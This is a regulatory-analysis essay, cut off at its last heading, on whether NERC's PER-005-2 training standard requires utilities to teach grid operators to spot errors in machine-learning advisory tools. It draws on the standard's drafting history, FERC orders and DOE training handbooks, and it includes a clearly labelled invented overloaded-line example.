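# Does NERC's training standard oblige utilities to teach operators how decision-support tools fail?

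## The training standard, the operator and the machine-learning advisory

PER-005-2 is the mandatory standard for training the people who run North America's high-voltage power grid in real time, and the people who support them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) wrote it, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved it in June 2014. The standard, titled *Operations Personnel Training*, requires "a systematic approach" to training and does not mention machine learning or decision-support software. Control rooms now use programs that learn from past data to forecast, warn or recommend, and those programs make mistakes. A utility has to teach its operators to do their jobs, but it is much less clear whether that includes teaching them to notice when such a program is wrong, or whether teaching them to use it is enough.

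### Who runs the grid, and who checks them

System operators staff control centers around the clock, where they watch line flows, voltages and frequency and order changes at power plants and substations. They work for three kinds of organisation. A balancing authority keeps generation equal to demand within its area. A transmission operator runs the lines and substations. A reliability coordinator oversees a wider region and can give orders to both. One company may hold several of these roles, as the California Independent System Operator (California ISO) does.

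PER-005-2 also covers transmission owners' employees who can act independently to operate the owner's lines from a local control center, and generator dispatchers who turn a grid operator's instruction into specific orders for several plants. "Utility" is shorthand for all the organisations the standard binds, although the regional grid operators among them own no power lines.

NERC's authority comes from section 215 of the Federal Power Act. When FERC approved the predecessor standard, PER-005-1, in 2010, it described NERC as the "Electric Reliability Organization" it had certified under that section. NERC drafts the standards and submits them to FERC for approval. FERC can also require NERC to do further work. FERC later recounted that, in the same 2010 order, it had noted that NERC had still not extended the training rules to certain generator dispatchers, or to the staff who plan outages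 and work out operating limits, and had not yet considered whether to include the people who support control-room software. PER-005-2 added the dispatchers and the planning staff.

NERC shares enforcement with Regional Entities, each of which monitors the utilities in one part of the continent. They audit, make spot checks, investigate complaints and receive utilities' reports of their own violations. A circular from one Regional Entity, ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), describes the process as risk-based and announces a new guide to how auditors assess a utility's internal controls. Canadian provinces adopt the standard separately. In British Columbia, the provincial utilities commission enforces NERC's text. Alberta's version, *Operations Personnel Training* by the provincial grid operator AESO, does not take effect until July 2029.

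### What PER-005-2 requires

The standard has six requirements:

- **R1.** Reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators must use a systematic approach to develop and implement a training program for their system operators.
- **R2.** Transmission owners must do the same for local control-center staff who can act independently.
- **R3.** The utility must verify, at least once, that each of these people can perform every real-time task on their assignment, and must do so within six months for any new or modified task.
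- **R4.** Utilities that control facilities with Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits (limits whose breach could start a cascading blackout), or that have protection systems or operating guides for dealing with a breach, must give these people emergency training on a simulator or similar technology.
- **R5.** The organisations under R1 must use a systematic approach to train their operations support staff on how their work affects the real-time tasks.
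- **R6.** Generator operators must use a systematic approach to train their central dispatchers on how their work affects the grid in normal and emergency conditions.

R1 is the main requirement. It requires each utility to draw up a task list of the real-time tasks that affect reliability, using a method it has defined and documented. The utility then designs training materials from the list, delivers the training, evaluates the program every calendar year, and makes any changes the evaluation shows are needed. Capability verification under R3 depends on the same list, and R3 is the only one of the six requirements to which NERC assigns a high risk factor. NERC does not supply the tasks, so two neighbouring utilities can have different lists and both comply.

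Training specialists commonly divide a systematic approach to training into five phases: analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation (ADDIE). Analysis establishes what the job consists of and what a person must know and be able to do to perform it. Design turns those findings into learning objectives, which state what the trainee will be able to do, under what conditions and to what standard. Development produces the lessons, exercises and tests. Implementation is the teaching itself. Evaluation checks whether the teaching worked, and its results go back into the analysis. NERC's references for utilities include the ADDIE model, which NERC credits to Florida State University in 1975, and handbooks from the US Department of Energy.

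The phases match the parts of R1 fairly well, except at the start. R1 explicitly requires a task list, but identifying the skills and knowledge behind each task appears only in the guidance that follows the requirements. It is debatable how much of that step the words "a systematic approach" require.

### What control rooms use now

A machine-learning advisory is a recommendation, forecast or warning from a model trained on data, which the operator may accept or reject. Forecasts are the most familiar kind. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages 90% of the state's electric load, has two forecasting tools in service, according to its paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). They predict how much charge the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The forecasts cover periods ranging from the next two hours,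 in five-minute steps, to the next week. The paper describes direct help with an operator's live decisions, such as advice on when to cut customers off in an emergency, only as a potential use.

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which covers 15 states and Manitoba, lets forecasts influence operations more directly. *Dynamic Reserve* (2026) describes how MISO predicts the combined effect of forecast errors, generator outages and similar surprises, and uses the prediction to set how much reserve capacity the market must hold. MISO has also worked on a digital assistant that answers operators' questions about control-room procedures. One reason, according to Parran's *Building Trust in LLMs*, is that veteran operators take valuable knowledge with them when they leave. RTO Insider's *MISO Usage, Outages Up in Fall 2025* reports that MISO thought its machine-learning risk predictor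 needed improvement after six missed calls. Zheng's *AI in Grid Operations and Planning* describes a tool built by New England's regional grid operator that estimates the probability of a transmission line failing in the forecast weather and alerts operators when that probability is high.

The California ISO has put language models to work on outage requests, the notices by which owners ask to take lines and generators out of service. When Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, described the project, it was a pilot: the tool would look for anomalies in new requests and recommend next steps, and operators would keep the final decision. It has since gone into production. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that it analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before the human reviewers start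 their day. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the tool, and the account gives speeds but no error rates. It does record that someone asked a 2026 panel of developers and users how to test for critical events that a model misses. Part of the answer was that people stay in the loop so that a missed signal has a second line of defense. (Some of those people may count as operations support staff, in which case R5 applies to them and not the fuller program under R1.)

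Tools that advise operators to change something on the grid are at an earlier stage. In March 2026 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, presented an alarm assistant that anyone can try online and that had just gained "basic suggested actions". EPRI (2026) maintains that built-in guardrails eliminate hallucinations, the invented content that language models sometimes produce. Even if they do, the assistant will still mislead operators when its data are wrong. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, has a research tool that sorts through large numbers of alarms and proposes actions for the operator to approve or reject. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* gives the example of redispatching generation, which means raising the output of some plants and lowering that of others. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of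 machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* includes congestion management, or keeping line flows within their limits, among the five uses that an international working group chose to study.

Nobody in this group proposes removing the operator. After PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, held a meeting on AI in October 2026, its chief strategy officer wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) that PJM was not talking about autonomous operation and that the operator's discretion mattered more than ever. The article also includes operator training among the things AI could help with. However, operators need information to exercise that discretion. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit are limiting wider use, and cites one expert's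 view that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted.

### Using a tool and knowing how it fails

In a tool loss, the screen goes blank or the data visibly stop, so the operator knows to manage without the tool. An operator can easily miss a tool error, in which an advisory still appears to be working but its output is wrong, missing or outdated.

Bad input data are one obvious cause. ERCOT acknowledges that much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed and hard to access, and warns that such data can make a model's predictions inaccurate. It also traced most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous inputs to the program that dispatches generators, and found that some problems could go undetected for more than six months. These were market errors, not overloaded lines, and the existing detection method used fixed rules.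 Still, they show that a control organisation can run on wrong inputs for months without noticing.

Tool operation training covers how to open a tool, read it and act on its output. Failure-mode training is instruction or practice in recognising the tool's errors and carrying on without it. The two differ in content rather than hours, so a utility could spend two days taking its operators through every screen of an alarm assistant without showing them a wrong answer.

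### An invented example: the overloaded line

In this invented example, a transmission line has a limit of 1,000 megawatts (MW), and a correct forecast puts its flow in the next hour at 1,060 MW. A machine-learning advisory recommends cutting a generator's output by 80 MW, with plants elsewhere making up the difference. The model estimates that each megawatt cut will reduce the flow on the line by 0.75 MW. The expected reduction is therefore 80 × 0.75 = 60 MW, which would bring the flow down to the limit.

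But another line nearby is out of service, and the model's data doesn't include that outage. The outage changes the paths the generator's power takes through the network, so each megawatt cut relieves the overloaded line by only 0.40 MW. The recommended 80 MW cut therefore relieves the line by 32 MW (80 × 0.40), leaving it at 1,028 MW, which is 28 MW over its limit. To reach 1,000 MW, the operator would have had to cut 150 MW (60 ÷ 0.40), nearly twice the recommended amount.

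Nothing on the screen looks wrong. The arithmetic is correct if the relief figure is 0.75, and an operator who has learned only to use the tool has little reason to doubt that figure. An operator with failure-mode training might compare the current outages with the model's inputs before acting, or might notice afterwards that the flow had dropped by only about half the expected amount and distrust the next recommendation. The example depends on an operator relying on a figure that no longer fits the network, which could also happen with a conventional network calculation that omitted the same outage.

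The advisory in the example goes further than the tools that ERCOT and the California ISO describe as in service. It is closer to the laboratory's research tool, which makes yes-or-no proposals.

### The argument for a duty

NERC's guidance contains a sample task very close to the one in the example. Given a breach of an operating limit on the transmission system, the operator is to implement the correct procedure and bring the loading back within normal limits. At 1,028 MW the operator has not done that. From here the case for a duty to teach tool errors runs through four premises:

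1. The standard binds a utility to work out the skills and knowledge that each listed task needs.
2. An operator who relies on the advisory is performing a listed task.
3. The operator does not perform the task acceptably without being able to catch wrong advice, and tool operation training does not give that ability.
4. What the analysis finds necessary must appear in the training.

So the training must cover recognising tool errors.

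The conclusion depends on all four premises, and a utility has a reasonable reply to each. It can answer that PER-005-2 prescribes a method and leaves the content of training to the utility, which knows its own grid. That would undercut both the duty to analyse skills in such detail and the duty to teach whatever the analysis finds. It can say that its task list covers relieving an overloaded line, and that the advisory is just one tool for doing this and needs no separate training. Or it can accept that operators must catch bad advice but maintain that they already can, because any competent operator watches the line's flow after a generator cut and cuts again if the flow is still too high. NERC's 2024 white paper on machine learning in real-time operations bears on that last reply. A utility can have a duty even if audits would rarely detect a breach, so whether an auditor would ever find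 a violation is a separate question.

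## What "a systematic approach" commits a utility to

According to Premise 1, the standard requires a utility to identify the skills and knowledge needed for each listed task. No requirement in PER-005-2 uses those words. R1 requires "a systematic approach", which none of the six requirements defines. The US nuclear regulator defines the same method in its own rules, but the phrase's meaning in PER-005-2 has to come from the guidance attached to the standard, the earlier versions, and what NERC and FERC wrote when one version replaced another.

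### Which parts of the standard bind

Under NERC's manual for writing standards, the only mandatory parts of a standard are the requirements, the section on who must comply and the effective dates. Each requirement comes with a measure, which describes the evidence a utility should have ready, and severity levels, which grade the ways of failing it. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2014), which asked FERC to approve PER-005-2, describes the severity levels as guidance on enforcement. The standard also has guidelines and a rationale, but departing from them is not a violation. The rationale consists of the drafters' explanations, which were in text boxes beside the requirements until NERC's board adopted the standard.

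The sentence that matters most to premise 1 is in the guidelines. According to NERC, any systematic approach to training will determine four things:

1. the skills and knowledge needed to perform the utility's listed tasks;
2. the training needed to achieve them;
3. whether the learner can perform the tasks acceptably, in training or on the job;
4. whether the training is effective, with adjustments as necessary.

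The first item is premise 1 almost word for word. As a guideline, it imposes no obligation. But NERC wrote it as a description of what every systematic approach does, and R1 makes a systematic approach mandatory. If the description is accurate, a utility that never identified the skills behind its tasks has not used a systematic approach and has therefore broken R1. A utility could ignore other parts of the guidelines and still comply. For instance, the pages on how to word a performance standard for a task began as a separate paper, NERC's *PER-005 System Operator Training Reference Document* (2007), whose stated purpose was to provide guidance.

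A utility has a good textual argument that it doesn't have to analyze the skills its operators need. R1 requires it to use a systematic approach to develop and implement a training program "as follows", then lists four parts: the task list, the materials, the delivery and the yearly evaluation. Those four parts may be the whole systematic approach, and none of them is an analysis of skills.

The severity levels count against that reading. They classify a failure to use a systematic approach as a High violation, the second-highest of four grades, and list it separately from failures under each of the four parts. If the phrase were only a label for the parts, the separate entry would be redundant. The entry also looks deliberate. In comments that NERC (2013) collected on an early draft, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, a regional reliability body, pointed out that the draft graded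 this failure for generator operators but not under R1. By December the drafting team had made the levels consistent, according to NERC's *Consideration of Comments Summary* (2013). Severity levels are only guidance, so this is evidence only of what the drafters meant.

### How the wording loosened

NERC's *System Personnel Training* (2007), the second draft of what became PER-005-1, was much stricter. It would have required every utility to complete all five phases of the method, from analysis to evaluation. Failing to show one phase would have been a High violation, and failing to show two would have been Severe. The draft also specified what each phase had to produce. Analysis had to produce a task list, with measurable or observable criteria for performing each task, and design had to produce learning objectives. Under a separate requirement, utilities would have had to compare actual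 with acceptable performance in each operator position at least once a year.

The draft included a generic list of tasks, one of which was "Verify data used in operation". Utilities were to pick every task their operators performed from the list, then add their own.

The version that NERC's board adopted in February 2009 names no phases and supplies no tasks, but it keeps one product of the design phase. Part R1.2 of PER-005-1, *System Personnel Training*, required a utility to design and develop "learning objectives and training materials" from its task list. The measure required the utility to have both ready for inspection, and failing to develop them was a High violation.

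PER-005-2 loosened the text again. The September edition of NERC's *Consideration of Comments Summary* (2013) explains that the drafting team removed the abbreviation "SAT", for systematic approach to training, because it might imply that only one model existed. The final requirements also omit the words "to training", and learning objectives no longer appear in the requirement, the measure or the severity level.

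| Text | Approach required | What the utility must design | Emergency training for operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 draft | Five named phases | Learning objectives and training content | At least 32 hours a year |
| PER-005-1 | "a systematic approach to training" | "learning objectives and training materials" | At least 32 hours every 12 months |
| PER-005-2 | "a systematic approach" | "training materials" | No minimum hours |

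A utility can fairly read this history as a retreat from prescription. But the strict 2007 draft is less useful for premise 1 than it seems, because its definition of the analysis phase covered tasks and performance criteria but not skills or knowledge. The sentence about skills and knowledge accompanies the least prescriptive of the three texts.

### The missing learning objectives

NERC told FERC in the 2014 petition that R1 contained "the same substantive requirements" as before and that the changes only made it clearer. It then listed five wording changes, with a reason for each. The deletion of "learning objectives" is not on the list, though NERC introduced the list with "among others" and so did not present it as complete. In one entry, NERC explains that new wording in the same part of R1 is meant to make clear that training materials must fit the utility's own tasks and not be generic,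 but it does not explain the deletion.

The drafting team's two summaries of replies to comments, from September and December 2013, give no reason either. In the September summary, one commenter worried that the draft's words "shall design and develop training materials" would stop a utility from hiring an outside firm to do the work. NERC answered that the utility was responsible for the materials, whoever produced them. The quoted words don't mention learning objectives, so these were evidently already gone from the draft. An informal group of industry experts, NERC staff and FERC staff had written that draft between February and July 2013, and NERC formed the official drafting team only after posting it, so the team probably inherited the deletion.

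The removal of learning objectives from the text can be read in two ways. One takes NERC at its word that naming them was redundant, because writing them is a normal part of the systematic approach the standard requires. The petition does claim to remove redundant requirements elsewhere in the standard. FERC could also see the change, because NERC attached a marked-up comparison of the two versions, and FERC approved the new text without commenting on the missing words.

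On the other reading, the deletion means that utilities no longer have to produce learning objectives. The old rule named both learning objectives and training materials, and the new one names only the materials. The measure changed in the same way, so a utility can now satisfy it with slides, exercises and handouts alone. This reading fits the drafters' wish to avoid imposing a single model, and it doesn't imply that anyone misled FERC, since NERC may sincerely have thought of learning objectives as paperwork.

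In practice, the second reading seems right about documents. A utility no longer has to keep a separate set of learning objectives for part 1.2, though one whose own training program calls for them is arguably still held to them, because part 1.2 now requires materials "according to its training program". (In comments that NERC (2014) collected that January, the utility Ameren asked for those words to be removed or for an explanation of which program they meant.) But the first reading seems right about substance. Anyone who argues that removing learning objectives from part 1.2 also ended the duty to find out what operators need to learn has to argue that NERC misdescribed R1 to its regulator.

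On either reading, premise 1 can still hold despite the deletion. Learning objectives come out of the design phase, and premise 1 concerns the analysis before it. The deletion does more to weaken premise 4, that the training must include whatever the analysis finds necessary.

### Duties that FERC found in the phrase

FERC has already decided that "a systematic approach" includes duties that the requirements do not list. In Order 693 of March 2007, FERC approved 83 of NERC's first 107 standards and told NERC to improve the ones on training. It directed NERC to use the systematic approach to training, identify what training should achieve for each job function, and tailor programs to those functions. NERC responded with PER-005-1.

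FERC approved that response in Order 742, printed in the Federal Register (2010). Paragraph 25 draws on Order 693 to describe the approach as a widely accepted method that keeps training "directly related to the needs of the position in question". It lists the method's objectives, including qualified training staff, entry requirements for trainees, the determination of program content, examinations and evaluation. It does not name skills or knowledge, but a utility would probably have to ask what a position demands in order to relate training to its needs.

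The order then turned to a practical problem. PER-005-1 was to replace older standards with some explicit training rules that it did not repeat, and FERC wanted to know whether those rules would lapse. It considered three:

- **Knowledge of the area.** The old rules required a reliability coordinator's operators to understand their own area, its neighbours and the organisations within it. FERC accepted NERC's explanation that PER-005-1 captured this and that it remained enforceable.
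- **Continual training.** The old rules required a plan for initial and continuing training. FERC found in paragraph 34 that any systematic approach would entail continual training, both to refresh operators' knowledge and to cover new tasks.
- **Competent trainers.** The old rules required a utility to identify its training staff, who had to know system operations and be able to teach. FERC held that this too was inherent in any systematic approach, and called it an "enforceable component" of R1.

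MidAmerican, the Southwest Power Pool and the transmission company ITC thought the rule on area knowledge would be hard to enforce unless the standard stated it. Kansas City Power & Light saw no need for continuing training on routine tasks. There were enough objections about trainers that FERC told NERC to consider an explicit rule in a later version, as NERC had offered to do. PER-005-2 contains no such rule, so the duty concerning trainers still depends on the phrase "a systematic approach".

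FERC came closest to stating premise 1 when the Southwest Power Pool and the utility Westar asked what it meant to consider each operator's individual needs. FERC answered in paragraph 46 that a training plan should address the gaps between the skills a particular job task requires and the operator's competency to carry it out. A utility can't measure such a gap without first knowing which skills the task requires. FERC also referred to a particular task, which supports the premise's claim that the analysis goes task by task. This support is limited because FERC was explaining the old part R1.2, which still included the words "learning objectives".

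FERC's test for the trainers and for continual training was whether they were inherent in any systematic approach. An analysis of skills and knowledge passes that test more easily than either, because the rest of the method follows from it. If R1 has not changed in substance, as NERC maintains, findings about the old R1 also apply to the new one.

The precedents give much less support for reading a particular training topic into the phrase. All three duties had been explicit rules before, and FERC was making sure that they survived the changeover. Recognising tool errors had never been an explicit rule, although something similar had been proposed. FERC's supporting statement for Order 742 says that the task force on the 2003 blackout urged NERC to require training for grid operators, their supervisors and IT staff to "recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity". That is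 not quite the same as spotting bad advice from a model, but it is close enough to show that the subject was known. Such training is not among the three duties that FERC found in the phrase, and PER-005-2 does not mention it.

### The 32-hour rule

PER-005-1 required every system operator to receive at least 32 hours of emergency training every 12 months. NERC dropped this minimum in PER-005-2 and called the removal its most substantive change to the standard's quality and content. NERC's defence of the decision contains the best evidence for premise 1.

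NERC argued that a fixed number of hours was unnecessary because R1 already made emergency training integral. Emergency operations are a large part of many real-time tasks, so a utility that follows the method will find that its operators need to train for them, and will also find out how much training they need. NERC then set out what R1 "obligates" a utility to do, in five steps:

1. put all its real-time reliability tasks on the list, including those that involve emergencies;
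2. analyse the skills and knowledge that its operators need to perform those tasks competently;
3. design training materials and requirements, including the amount and frequency of emergency training;
4. deliver the emergency training;
5. evaluate the program every calendar year and make any necessary changes.

NERC tied the first, third, fourth and fifth steps to numbered parts of R1. It gave no part number for the second step, analysing skills and knowledge, and none of the parts contains it. That duty can therefore only come from the words "a systematic approach", and NERC used the word "obligates".

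The statement appears in a filing and is not a rule. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) records NERC's reasoning about the 32 hours without endorsing or disputing it. But NERC wrote the standard, and it was telling its regulator what the standard required in order to win approval for removing an explicit protection. If R1 does not oblige utilities to analyse skills, NERC's stated reason for dropping the 32 hours does not hold.

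Some utilities doubted the reasoning at the time. Ameren pointed out that a utility has to verify an operator's ability to perform a task only once, unless the task is new or changes. It asked what would then require annual emergency training on anything other than system restoration and the loss of a control center. It added that the 32 hours came from an older rule that existed partly because of the 2003 blackout. In its petition, NERC answers this concern by quoting FERC's finding on continual training, so it uses one unwritten duty to support another. Arizona Public Service, by contrast, thought it appropriate for each utility to identify its own training requirements.

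The episode also helps the utilities' side. NERC's project page for the revision, *Project 2010-01 Training*, describes leaving the hours to each utility as inherent in the systematic approach. The phrase therefore made emergency training compulsory, because the tasks already included emergencies, but let the utility decide the amount. A utility could accept all of this and still deny that judging a machine-learning advisory is part of any task on its list.

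### What the utility may decide for itself

Both NERC and FERC have stressed that the utility chooses its own method. Baltimore Gas and Electric wanted FERC to require the whole industry to use the Department of Energy's main handbook, which was written chiefly for nuclear facilities. Wisconsin Electric feared that FERC was about to do so. It objected that the factors FERC had mentioned, such as a trainee's education and medical fitness, would become a compliance checklist outside the text of the standard, and it asked FERC to approve the standard without adding unstated requirements. FERC replied in Order 742 that it was not mandating the handbook, though it considered the handbook a particularly good and relevant model. It also noted that the handbook describes the classical method as slow and laborious in some cases and encourages users to consider alternatives.

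The ISO/RTO Council, which represents the regional grid operators, liked that "systematic approach to training" appeared in lower case in the standard, because this left each organisation some flexibility. The drafting team of PER-005-2 took the same view. When commenters complained that the five-phase method suits training in how to perform a job but not in background knowledge, NERC replied that the team used "systematic approach" in a generic sense and expected utilities to follow three principles: assess training needs, conduct the training, and evaluate it.

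That reply is the best support for a utility that wants to do very little analysis. "Assess training needs" is much vaguer than identifying the skills and knowledge behind every task. A utility might assess its needs by asking shift supervisors once a year what their people find difficult. However, the team was answering questions about R5 and R6, which cover support staff and generator dispatchers. The same document explains that these groups need less extensive training than system operators and that R1 requires a full training program. The three principles look like a minimum for everyone, and R1 may well require more.

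The petition lets utilities choose how to do the analysis, but they still have to do one. Just before saying that utilities may decide how to apply the principles, NERC lists the same four determinations that appear in the guidelines and writes that models differ but any effective one will determine the skills and knowledge necessary for the position. The petition's list refers to the position where the guidelines refer to tasks, so a utility could claim that one analysis of the operator's job as a whole is enough. However, when NERC discusses R1 later in the petition, it refers to tasks and their associated skills.

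FERC made a similar distinction in 2014. PJM had criticised PER-005-2 as prescriptive and asked whether an industry accreditation scheme could be used to comply. FERC answered that it could, as long as the scheme met all of the standard's requirements, but that a scheme with a fundamentally different approach would need a new or revised standard.

A utility could cite one more part of the drafting history. FERC had asked NERC to consider mandatory training for the staff who keep control-room software available, up to date and producing usable results. NERC's analysts examined 208 grid events whose causes they had coded. Human error or lack of training was a possible factor in 44 of them and, on closer inspection, a contributing factor in 10. Six of the 10 involved the loss of control-room software or of the system that gathers its data, and the analysts attributed only two of the six to a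 lack of training. NERC decided that the evidence did not justify requiring training for these staff. FERC accepted the decision but told NERC to reassess it if later events suggested that the training was needed.

So NERC considered training connected with software and chose not to require it. But that decision concerned the people who maintain the software, not the operators who rely on it, and the six events were tool losses. If an operator acts on wrong advice and no harm follows, there may be no event to report. The data also end in May 2013, before the machine-learning advisories now in control rooms.

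### How much of premise 1 survives

A utility must work out what skills and knowledge its listed tasks need. NERC told FERC in 2014 that R1 obliges utilities to do this, which fits both FERC's account of skill gaps and the separate severity level for failing to use a systematic approach. The guidelines alone could not establish the obligation. The opposing evidence mostly concerns the form of the analysis. A utility need not use the five phases or the Department of Energy's handbook, or keep formal learning objectives to satisfy part 1.2. It could have a few experienced operators talk through each task together, since NERC's own reference list includes a handbook on that technique.

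The premise is weaker on how detailed the analysis must be. For the task of relieving an overloaded line, one utility might write that the operator must know the procedure and be able to order a change in generation. Another might add that the operator must be able to check whether an advisory's outage data are current. Both have analysed the task, and the phrase "a systematic approach" doesn't settle whether the first utility left out something required. That depends on whether following the advisory is part of the task.

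## Whether following an advisory is part of a listed task

Premise 2 is that an operator who relies on a machine-learning advisory is performing a task on the utility's list. Part 1.1 of R1 lets each utility build that list using its own documented method, so whether the premise is true could vary from one control room to the next. NERC does not prescribe how finely the method should divide the work or whether a task statement should name the operator's tools. The utility must have the method and the list ready for inspection. Having no list at all is a Severe violation, the highest grade, but no severity level covers a list that omits a task.

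NERC told FERC in 2014 that R1 requires a utility to list all its real-time reliability tasks. Relieving an overloaded line is plainly one of them, though the utility chooses how to word the task.

### Three ways to list the overloaded line

In the earlier invented example, the advisory recommends a cut too small to relieve the line. A utility could list the operator's work there in three ways.

- **The advisory is a task of its own.** The entry might read "Use the congestion advisory to choose a change in generation". The utility then has to design training materials for using the advisory and verify that each operator can use it. A trainer could fill such a course with screens and menus. But the operator may accept or reject the advice, and nobody can teach that decision without explaining what would justify a rejection.
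- **The advisory is a condition of the task.** The entry might read "Given a recommendation from the congestion advisory, bring the line's flow within its limit". Some recommendations will be wrong, and an operator who can cope only with the right ones can do only part of this task. The utility could narrow the entry to "given a correct recommendation", but operators have no way of knowing in advance which recommendations are correct.
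- **The entry doesn't mention the advisory.** NERC's own sample task, bringing the loading back within limits, takes this form. Training on the advisory then depends on whether the utility, when it analyses the task, notices that its operators use the advisory to perform it.

All three entries describe the same operator making the same cut. An operator who follows the advice is performing a listed task under each entry, so premise 2 holds for the overloaded line whichever wording the utility picks. The wording does affect how easily the utility can overlook the advisory. Under the third entry, whether the utility catches the advisory depends entirely on the analysis that follows.

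### From the job to its skills

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Training Program Handbook* (1994), which FERC declined to make mandatory, gives the fullest account of that analysis among the references attached to PER-005-2. In June 2014, the month FERC approved PER-005-2, the department reissued the handbook, changed many uses of "must" and "shall" to "should", and added the sentence "This Handbook contains no requirements." The handbook is useful here because it shows the full method.

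The analysis phase has three parts:

1. **Needs analysis** establishes whether training is the right remedy. Poor performance may come from faulty equipment or inadequate procedures, which a course won't fix.
2. **Job analysis** produces the task list. Analysts read procedures, equipment manuals and reports of past incidents, and watch people at work. They divide the job into duty areas and write a statement for each task. A small group of experts, workers and supervisors can then confirm that the list includes every task the workers perform and nothing that belongs to another job. Workers rate the tasks, and the organisation uses the ratings to decide which ones need formal training.
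3. **Task analysis** takes the selected tasks one at a time. For each, the analyst records the starting conditions, the standard for acceptable performance, the steps (which the handbook calls elements), and the knowledge, skills and abilities behind them.

An advisory that is missing from the task statement can still appear in the task analysis. One of the sample forms for that analysis has a space for tools and equipment, where an analyst would enter the advisory for the overloaded line. The elements of the task might be to confirm the overload, read the recommendation, decide whether to accept it, order the change in generation, and confirm that the flow has fallen. A second form has a column for the knowledge and skills that go with each element, and the analyst would have to write something there for "decide whether to accept it."

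The U.S. Department of Energy lets analysts cite an existing procedure instead of recording the conditions, standards and elements, as long as the procedure covers them adequately. This shortcut could leave out the decision about whether to follow an advisory. A procedure that predates the advisory won't mention it, and one updated to read "consult the advisory and redispatch generation" omits the decision about whether to accept the advice.

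The standard also cites the U.S. Department of Energy's *Table-Top Needs Analysis* (1996), which describes a two- to five-day meeting of workers, supervisors, other experts and trainers. They clarify the request, plan the analysis, collect data on expected and actual performance, identify the gaps, find the causes, choose solutions and brief management. New equipment or tools can prompt such a meeting, so a utility could hold one when it installs an advisory. The method covers only needs analysis, so a utility would have to use the main handbook to identify the skills behind a task. That handbook also accepts a meeting of experts as a way to collect the information.

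A table-top meeting could easily miss tool errors, because it looks for gaps in performance. Operators who have followed wrong advice without noticing have no gap to report, and neither do their supervisors. Even when the group finds a gap, it may choose a remedy other than training, such as a job aid, a new tool or a redesigned workstation. A utility that found its operators missing outdated inputs might reasonably put the age of the data on the screen before it thought of a course. (The U.S. Department of Energy cancelled this handbook in February 2016, though PER-005-2 still lists it.)

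A third reference, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Alternative systematic approaches to training* (1995), offers quicker techniques and advises trainers to consider the complexity of the job and the consequences of error when choosing among them. In one of them, templating, trainers can start from a list of the facility's systems and derive learning objectives for operating or maintaining each one. A utility that did this would cover the advisory because it is a system in the control room, without having to decide whether using it is a task. But part 1.2 requires training materials based on the task list, so a template can only supplement the task analysis.

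### Likely errors and equipment faults

The main handbook's task analysis has no step for recording the mistakes a worker is likely to make or the faults the equipment may develop. The sample forms have no space for either, or for cues, the signs that a worker should begin a step or suspect that something is wrong. An analyst could fill in every box for the overloaded line without writing that the advisory can be mistaken. This gives a utility that wants to keep its analysis short a strong argument, because it could do so under the fullest model on NERC's reference list.

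The method gives an alert analyst several chances to find the problem. The sources for a job analysis include incident reports and any data on "extremely effective or ineffective performance". The sample questionnaire, which covers operators of a uranium plant, lists "Identify abnormal conditions" and "Verify tank car sample results" as separate tasks. For the design phase, the U.S. Department of Energy suggests equipment status and "problem situations or contingencies" as conditions for a learning objective, and its example is a trainee troubleshooting a malfunctioning feedwater pump. Those conditions are supposed to come from the analysis, so the department evidently expects analysts to have found some malfunctions.

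The pump is an imperfect precedent, though, because the trainee knows from the start that it has malfunctioned and has to find the cause, while the hard part of a tool error is noticing it. Incident reports also help little with a new advisory, which has no history. MISO, whose machine-learning risk predictor had already missed six calls, would have more failures to show its analysts than a utility in its first month with a similar tool.

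### Rating a rare tool error

Under the main handbook's rating system, a rare tool error can receive either the most training or no formal training. Workers score each task from 1 to 5 for difficulty, importance and frequency, and analysts run the averages through a decision tree with three outcomes. "Train" means formal training, "overtrain" means formal training plus periodic practice, and "no train" means that people can learn the task on the job. Difficulty and importance normally count for more than frequency, but each organisation sets its own cutoffs.

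Suppose operators relieve an overloaded line about once a week, which scores 4 for frequency on the sample questionnaire. Doing it badly could leave equipment over its operating limit, which scores 3 for importance. The advisory supplies the size of the cut, so the operators give the task only 2 for difficulty. Suppose also that the utility's rule is to provide formal training for any task that scores at least 3 for importance or difficulty, and to add periodic practice if difficulty is at least 4 and frequency is no more than 2.

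| Entry in the survey | Importance | Difficulty | Frequency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve an overloaded line | 3 | 2 | 4 | Train |
| Relieve an overloaded line when the advisory is wrong | 3 | 4 | 1 | Overtrain |
| Use the congestion advisory | 2 | 1 | 4 | No train |

If the survey has only the first entry, tool errors barely affect its difficulty rating. Suppose the advisory is wrong for one overload in 50, or about once a year, and that this case deserves a 4 for difficulty while the other 49 deserve a 2. The average is (49 × 2 + 1 × 4) ÷ 50 = 2.04, so the hard case raises the rating by 0.04. Even that increase would disappear, because the questionnaire instructs workers to rate difficulty "in the typical setting or location, rather than in unusual circumstances".

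When listed as a separate entry, the same event gets the most training of the three. The questionnaire leaves room for such entries because the U.S. Department of Energy expects the list to include emergencies that workers are responsible for but may never have handled, but someone has to think of adding them. In the third row, the operators rated the advisory 2 for importance because they pictured themselves reading a screen. If they had pictured themselves accepting a bad recommendation, they would have rated it 3, and the utility's rule would have required formal training.

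A utility could also exclude the error by giving more weight to frequency. But a rule that dropped everything operators do once a year or less would exclude restoring the grid after a blackout too, which no utility would leave to learning on the job. PER-005-2 limits the effect of such a rule, because utilities must verify operators' capabilities even for listed tasks they have decided operators can learn on the job.

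### NERC's abandoned task list

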